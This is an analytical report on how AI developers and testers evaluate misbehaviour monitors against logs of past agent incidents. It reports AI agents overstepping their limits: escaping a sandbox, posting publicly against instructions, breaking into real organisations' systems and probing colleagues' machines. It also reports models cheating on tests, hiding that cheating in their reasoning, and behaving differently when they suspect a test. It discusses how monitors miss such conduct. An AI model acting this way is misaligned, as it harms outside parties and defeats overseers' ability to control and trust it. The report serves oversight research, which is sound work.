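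Outside testers can avoid some of these disputes by testing several companies' models in the same way. The research organisation FAR.AI did this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which measures how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI did not reliably jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. The test covers all of a model's safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the classifiers.

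After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that it says blocks over 99% of attempts to use that method, according to ThreatCluster. This is a good result for a regression test, but it would take another red-teaming challenge to estimate how well the updated safeguards handle new methods. Such challenges are becoming a regular source of new attacks. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public contest with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

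## Testing misbehaviour monitors on past agent logs

Developers can collect thousands of old jailbreaks, but they know of only a few serious incidents in which an AI agent caused harm nobody asked for. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each tested monitors on misbehaviour by agents in their own systems or evaluations.

An agent's log usually contains its written reasoning, the commands it ran and their results. A tester can give this stored log to a monitor and note which steps it flags. The log never changes, so the test is easy to repeat, but it can't show what the agent would have done if the monitor had stopped it. The tester can also rebuild the environment and run the agent again with the monitor switched on. This shows how the agent reacts when the monitor intervenes, although the agent may act differently the second time. OpenAI reran its agent, AISI used stored logs, and Anthropic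 used stored logs and reran parts of them.

### OpenAI's paused model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work unaided for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. In one case, it was told to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted them publicly on GitHub. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on.

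OpenAI paused the model in response. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, turned the failures into new evaluations and built a new monitor. Many earlier controls checked one action at a time, but this monitor checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting round a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

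OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying "a small set" of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

OpenAI doesn't say how many environments it replayed, how many misaligned actions the model took or how many the safeguards caught. Suppose there were 20 such actions and the old safeguards would have caught 2. New safeguards would have caught considerably more whether they caught 10 or 19, but recall would be 50% in the first case and 95% in the second. It also matters how the misses were found. People who read every run in full would probably find most of them, while another automated scan might overlook the same actions as the monitor. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies'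 claims about keeping control of their models are generally too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and the replay result is a good example.

OpenAI notes that the model won't necessarily repeat a misaligned action in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. Recall should therefore include only the runs in which the model misbehaves again. If it misbehaves in 6 of 10 environments and the monitor catches 5 cases, recall is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Counting the four runs without misbehaviour as successes would raise the score to 90%. A monitor that pauses sessions can also affect its own score, because it prevents any misbehaviour that would have followed the pause. OpenAI doesn't say whether the monitor paused sessions during the replay, or whether the model was the original version or the retrained one.

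It is also unclear how severe the misses were. In one, the model looked through other live machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The command did no damage, but the monitor would presumably have missed it even if it had worked. When testing a monitor, it would be better to grade each action by the harm it could have done.

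Even with full counts, the replay would be weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour, because OpenAI designed the monitor in response to the same incidents. The replay is more useful as a regression test, which checks whether the new safeguards catch the known failures. OpenAI needed to know this before it let anyone use the model again, and a serious miss would have been a good reason to wait.

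OpenAI also found that when a model improved on evaluations derived from real incidents, it behaved more safely once deployed. This is some evidence for relying on past incidents, but OpenAI gives no figures, and the finding is about how the model behaves, not how much the monitor catches. The company also changed the model's training, the monitoring and the users' controls at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much each contributed.

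OpenAI observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed. This is closer to a forward test, but its value depends on how much the model was used. If there were 300 long sessions, the true rate of serious circumvention could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, even if OpenAI had noticed every case. OpenAI also kept adjusting the safeguards during this period to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so the replay result may no longer apply to the version in use.

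Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account. But he objected that OpenAI hadn't explained why its earlier system caught the behaviour only after the fact, or how the new one would catch behaviour that nobody had anticipated. The replay can't show whether the new system would do this, since every environment in it came from a known failure. The monitor might still do well on new failures, because getting round a restriction is a broader category than the incidents OpenAI saw. To find out, OpenAI could have designed the monitor using some of the incidents and tested it on different ones.

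### Anthropic's transcript search

Anthropic's four incidents came to light after the company checked its own logs. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026), it did so because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and The State of AI reports that two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have gone unrecorded for much longer.

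Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's larger search of 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected about 2% of the transcripts for Claude to read. The search found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four Anthropic already knew about.

An incident has to pass both stages to be found, so their recalls multiply:

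recall of the search = (share of incidents that the first stage selects) × (share of those that the second stage recognises).

If the first stage selected 90% of incidents and Claude recognised 80% of those, the search would find 72%. To find 90% overall, each stage would need a recall of about 95%. Improving the second stage can't recover incidents that the first stage discarded. The first stage also determines what kinds of incident the search can find. An agent that destroyed a colleague's files without going online might leave no sign of internet access, so the search provides little evidence about such behaviour.

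Both stages also depend on having the right transcripts. The transcript of the fourth incident wasn't among those in Anthropic's first search, so even a better reader would have missed it. Similarly, a monitor that does well in a replay can't catch anything in daily use if it doesn't read the relevant traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks.

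Finding 4 out of 4 known incidents is compatible with a recall as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. But the search also found no new incidents, which is useful evidence in itself. If its recall were only 47% and there had been five more incidents of the same kind, the chance of missing all five would be

(1 − 0.47)⁵ ≈ 4%.

Even with a fairly poor search, then, it would be surprising if five or more similar incidents remained in those transcripts.

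This calculation treats the incidents as independent, but they were far from independent. All four happened in security exercises built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had left the internet connection open. In each exercise, the model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret piece of text, and was told that it had no internet access. If the incidents were so alike that finding one meant finding all four, the result would count as only 1 out of 1, and the lower bound on recall would fall to 5%. A search with 5% recall would miss all ten of ten further incidents about 60% of the time.

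The truth is probably somewhere in between, because the incidents involved four different models and unfolded in different ways. Counting runs instead of incidents would make the result look stronger without adding much evidence. Finding 7 out of 7 runs would raise the lower bound to 65%, but four of those runs came from one incident and had the same target.

Anthropic also knew about all four incidents before it began the larger search. Even if nobody adjusted the search to find them, the company was looking for more of what it had already seen. The result is good evidence that few similar incidents occurred, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's agents did nothing else as serious.

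### Which monitors would have caught the incidents

Anthropic then tested several monitors on three of the four incidents. In the first, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the second, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target. In the third, an internal research model tried to enter several outside systems and got into one, but stopped when it identified its target as real.

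| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitors for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifiers for cyber misuse | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Claude Code's auto-mode classifier | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reads logs afterwards | Missed (flagged about 1% of actions) | Caught (flagged about 50% of actions) | Caught, probably because the model mentioned the harm |

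The classifiers for cyber misuse flagged all three incidents, but they would also have flagged these exercises if nothing had gone wrong. They first flagged each transcript near its start, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise, and they flagged many steps that the models took before reaching the internet. Anthropic doesn't use them in security evaluations because they flag too much there. Their score is therefore poor evidence that they can distinguish an attack on a real company from a permitted exercise. It is better evidence that an ordinary customer would struggle to get Claude to carry out such an attack, since the classifiers wouldn't need to make that distinction for a customer.

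Most of the 141,000 transcripts in Anthropic's first search came from security evaluations that were similar to the ones with incidents but in which it found none. Running each monitor on a few thousand of these transcripts would have given a useful estimate of its false alarm rate, but the published comparison doesn't include false alarm rates.

The new monitors for sandbox escapes also caught everything, but Anthropic built them for this kind of failure, so their result is mainly a regression test. Anthropic built the misuse classifiers and the auto-mode classifier for other purposes, so their results are more relevant to failures nobody has prepared for. The offline monitor is meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions like these. It caught two of the three incidents. The Wilson interval for 2 out of 3 runs from 21% to 94%, so the reasons for each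 catch and miss are more informative than the percentage.

Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The offline monitor treated this as true and classified the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. The reasoning helped the monitor in the case of the internal research model, because that model had written about the harm in its reasoning. Anthropic thinks the monitor would otherwise probably have missed the incident. A company could therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raised a flag, but it would also have to deal with the false alarms from both.

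These scores also depend on what counts as a catch. If a monitor flags 1% of the actions in a 1,000-action run, it raises ten flags, and a lenient tester could call that a catch. Anthropic counted it as a likely miss, which seems right when people have to find those ten flags among flags from many other runs.

The auto-mode classifier blocks actions instead of reporting them later. An agent can carry on after a block, so blocking a few of its actions may prevent little. Three blocks in a row trigger a prompt asking the user whether to continue. If each block were independent of the others, any three consecutive actions would trigger this prompt 29% of the time for Mythos 5 (0.66³), but only about 0.03% for the internal research model (0.07³). Anthropic therefore counts the classifier as mostly failing on the third incident, even though it would have blocked some of the model's actions.

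A stored log can't show what would have happened after a block, so Anthropic reran the models from the points where the classifier would have blocked them. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target. Mythos 5 often tried similar actions, and the classifier blocked it again. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these tests, and it doesn't know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

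In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August 2026 account of this risk for the research organisation METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a company's own account can test its reasoning, but they can't count the incidents that the monitors missed.

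### The UK institute's cheating monitor

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that AISI ran five models 475 times each in its security tests and used its cheating monitor to check the logs. Cheating meant going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal. AISI tested the monitor on examples found by hand and revised it several times to reduce false alarms. AISI found attempted cheating by every model and described its counts as lower bounds.

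A lower bound is a more cautious claim than an estimate of the monitor's recall, and it depends less on the examples found by hand. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of those examples. If AISI assumed that the monitor also catches 90% of all cheating, it could divide its counts by 0.9 to estimate the true totals. But people may have found mostly obvious cheating, and the monitor could catch much less of the subtler kind, which would make the estimates too low. A lower bound would still be correct, because missed cases only put the true total further above it.

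However, false alarms can make a supposed lower bound too high. If a share *p* of runs involve cheating, the count from a monitor with recall *r* and false alarm rate *f* is, on average, no higher than the true total only if

*f*(1 − *p*) ≤ (1 − *r*)*p*,

which means that there are no more false alarms than missed cases. Suppose a model cheats in 40 of its 475 runs, and the monitor catches 30 of them. It can raise up to 10 false alarms on the 435 honest runs, a rate of 2.3%, before the count exceeds the true total. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it would flag about 22 honest runs, and the supposed minimum of 52 would be higher than the real number.

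False alarms are most likely to make the count too high for the models that cheat least. If a model cheats in only 4 runs and the monitor catches 3, two false alarms bring the count to 5. AISI's efforts to reduce false alarms were therefore important, even if they made the monitor miss more cheating. But in its account, AISI doesn't give a false alarm rate or say whether people checked every flag behind the published counts. NIST, the US standards agency, had people check every case of successful cheating that it reported from a similar search. A count checked this way is a lower bound as long as the reviewers are right, whatever the tool's false alarm rate.

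Lower bounds are also hard to compare. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. Suppose a weaker model cheats in 20% of runs and the monitor catches 90% of those cases, while a stronger one cheats in 30% but hides it better, so the monitor catches only 60%. Both would appear to cheat in 18% of runs. AISI's data are good evidence that all five models sometimes try to cheat, but they don't show which one tries most often.

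### New kinds of failure in new models

An incident record comes from older models, and a new model may misbehave in a way that those models never did. OpenAI's earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, so their logs would have contained few examples of an agent that kept trying for an hour. A monitor could have scored perfectly on those logs without being tested on the behaviour that later caused the pause.

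In Anthropic's incidents, two models failed in different ways at nearly the same task. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 explained away the evidence that the outside world was real. If Anthropic had tested its offline monitor only on the Opus 4.7 incident, the monitor would have caught 1 out of 1 and then missed the more worrying Mythos 5 incident.

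A newer model may misbehave less often in some situations but not in others. Anthropic reran several models from the points in the logs just before the original model did something harmful. At the point taken from the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 avoided the harmful action every time, while Mythos 5 had avoided it only about 23% of the time. At the point taken from the internal research model's log, Opus 5 almost never avoided the harmful action there. The newer models had to continue from another model's actions and took only one step, so these percentages are a poor guide to how they would behave in a complete run. But they suggest that the mix of incidents can change a lot from one model to the next, and a monitor's recall depends on that mix.

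Testers can simulate the arrival of a new model by designing the monitor without any incidents from the newest model, then testing it on those incidents. This is similar to holding out a family of jailbreaks when testing a jailbreak detector. The result would be very uncertain because there are so few serious incidents, but it would be more relevant to the next model than a score on incidents used to design the monitor. Minor misbehaviour is more common and could allow a larger test, as long as testers report those results separately.

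A company can also start a forward test of its monitor on the first day it uses a new model. That would partly answer Mowshowitz's objection, because nobody could have designed the monitor around a failure they hadn't yet seen.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may recognise a rebuilt environment as a test and behave better than it would in real use. The replay would then contain fewer incidents, and perhaps only the clumsier ones, since an agent that suspects someone is watching might avoid the others. Anthropic says this risk could grow as models become more capable. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm when told that no outside observer would read its reply.

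Suspecting that a situation isn't real can also make an agent behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran each model in it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. In all of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 either treated the whole environment as fake or decided that the people in it were bots or actors.

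In these replications the models were right that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how often they would do the same in a real one. Using the harmful runs to develop a monitor is also risky, because a developer might reasonably teach it to be lenient when an agent says it is in a simulation, which is true in these runs. The monitor would then be more likely to miss an incident like the original one, where Mythos 5 said the same thing and was wrong.

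When a monitor is tested on stored logs of real incidents, the agent can't react to the test because its behaviour is already fixed. These logs are scarce, but a tester can use them to check whether results from simulations also apply to real incidents. If a monitor catches 95% of simulated incidents but only half of the real ones, the simulations are probably too easy or different in some important way.

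### Misbehaviour that leaves few traces

The incidents available for testing are mostly ones in which the agent left plenty of evidence. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that recent incidents were much easier to notice because the models' reasoning and system logs contained so much evidence. OpenAI's model explained to the user what it was doing, and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal evidence in its four incidents. Mowshowitz similarly points out that people often learn a model has escaped its sandbox because the model reports that it has finished its task, and that they may never hear about an escape it doesn't report.

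Candid reasoning makes an incident both more likely to be recorded and easier for a monitor to catch. This selective recording makes the covariance between the two positive and the score too high. Less candid misbehaviour is already common in tests. AISI found that models often didn't mention their cheating in their reasoning, and described it as wrong less than half the time when asked about it afterwards. A monitor that looks mainly for admissions would miss many of these cases.

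A tester can get some idea of how a monitor would handle quieter incidents by removing helpful evidence from the logs of known ones. The tester first removes the agent's reasoning and its messages to the user, leaving only its actions and their results, and can then remove any warnings that other systems raised at the time. If recall falls from 90% to 40%, the monitor depends heavily on evidence that future agents may not provide. Removing evidence can also improve a monitor's performance. In Anthropic's experiment with the Mythos 5 log, the monitor did much better without the agent's reasoning.

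Editing known logs still can't reproduce an incident in which the agent stopped the evidence from being recorded or deleted it afterwards. Rein therefore recommends protecting the systems that record and display an agent's behaviour as carefully as any other critical security system. Developers also need records that the agent can't change, such as network traffic stored on a separate machine, and should compare these with the agent's own log. AISI discovered its July incident through an alarm on outgoing network traffic, and a monitor that read only the agent's account of its work might have had much less evidence.
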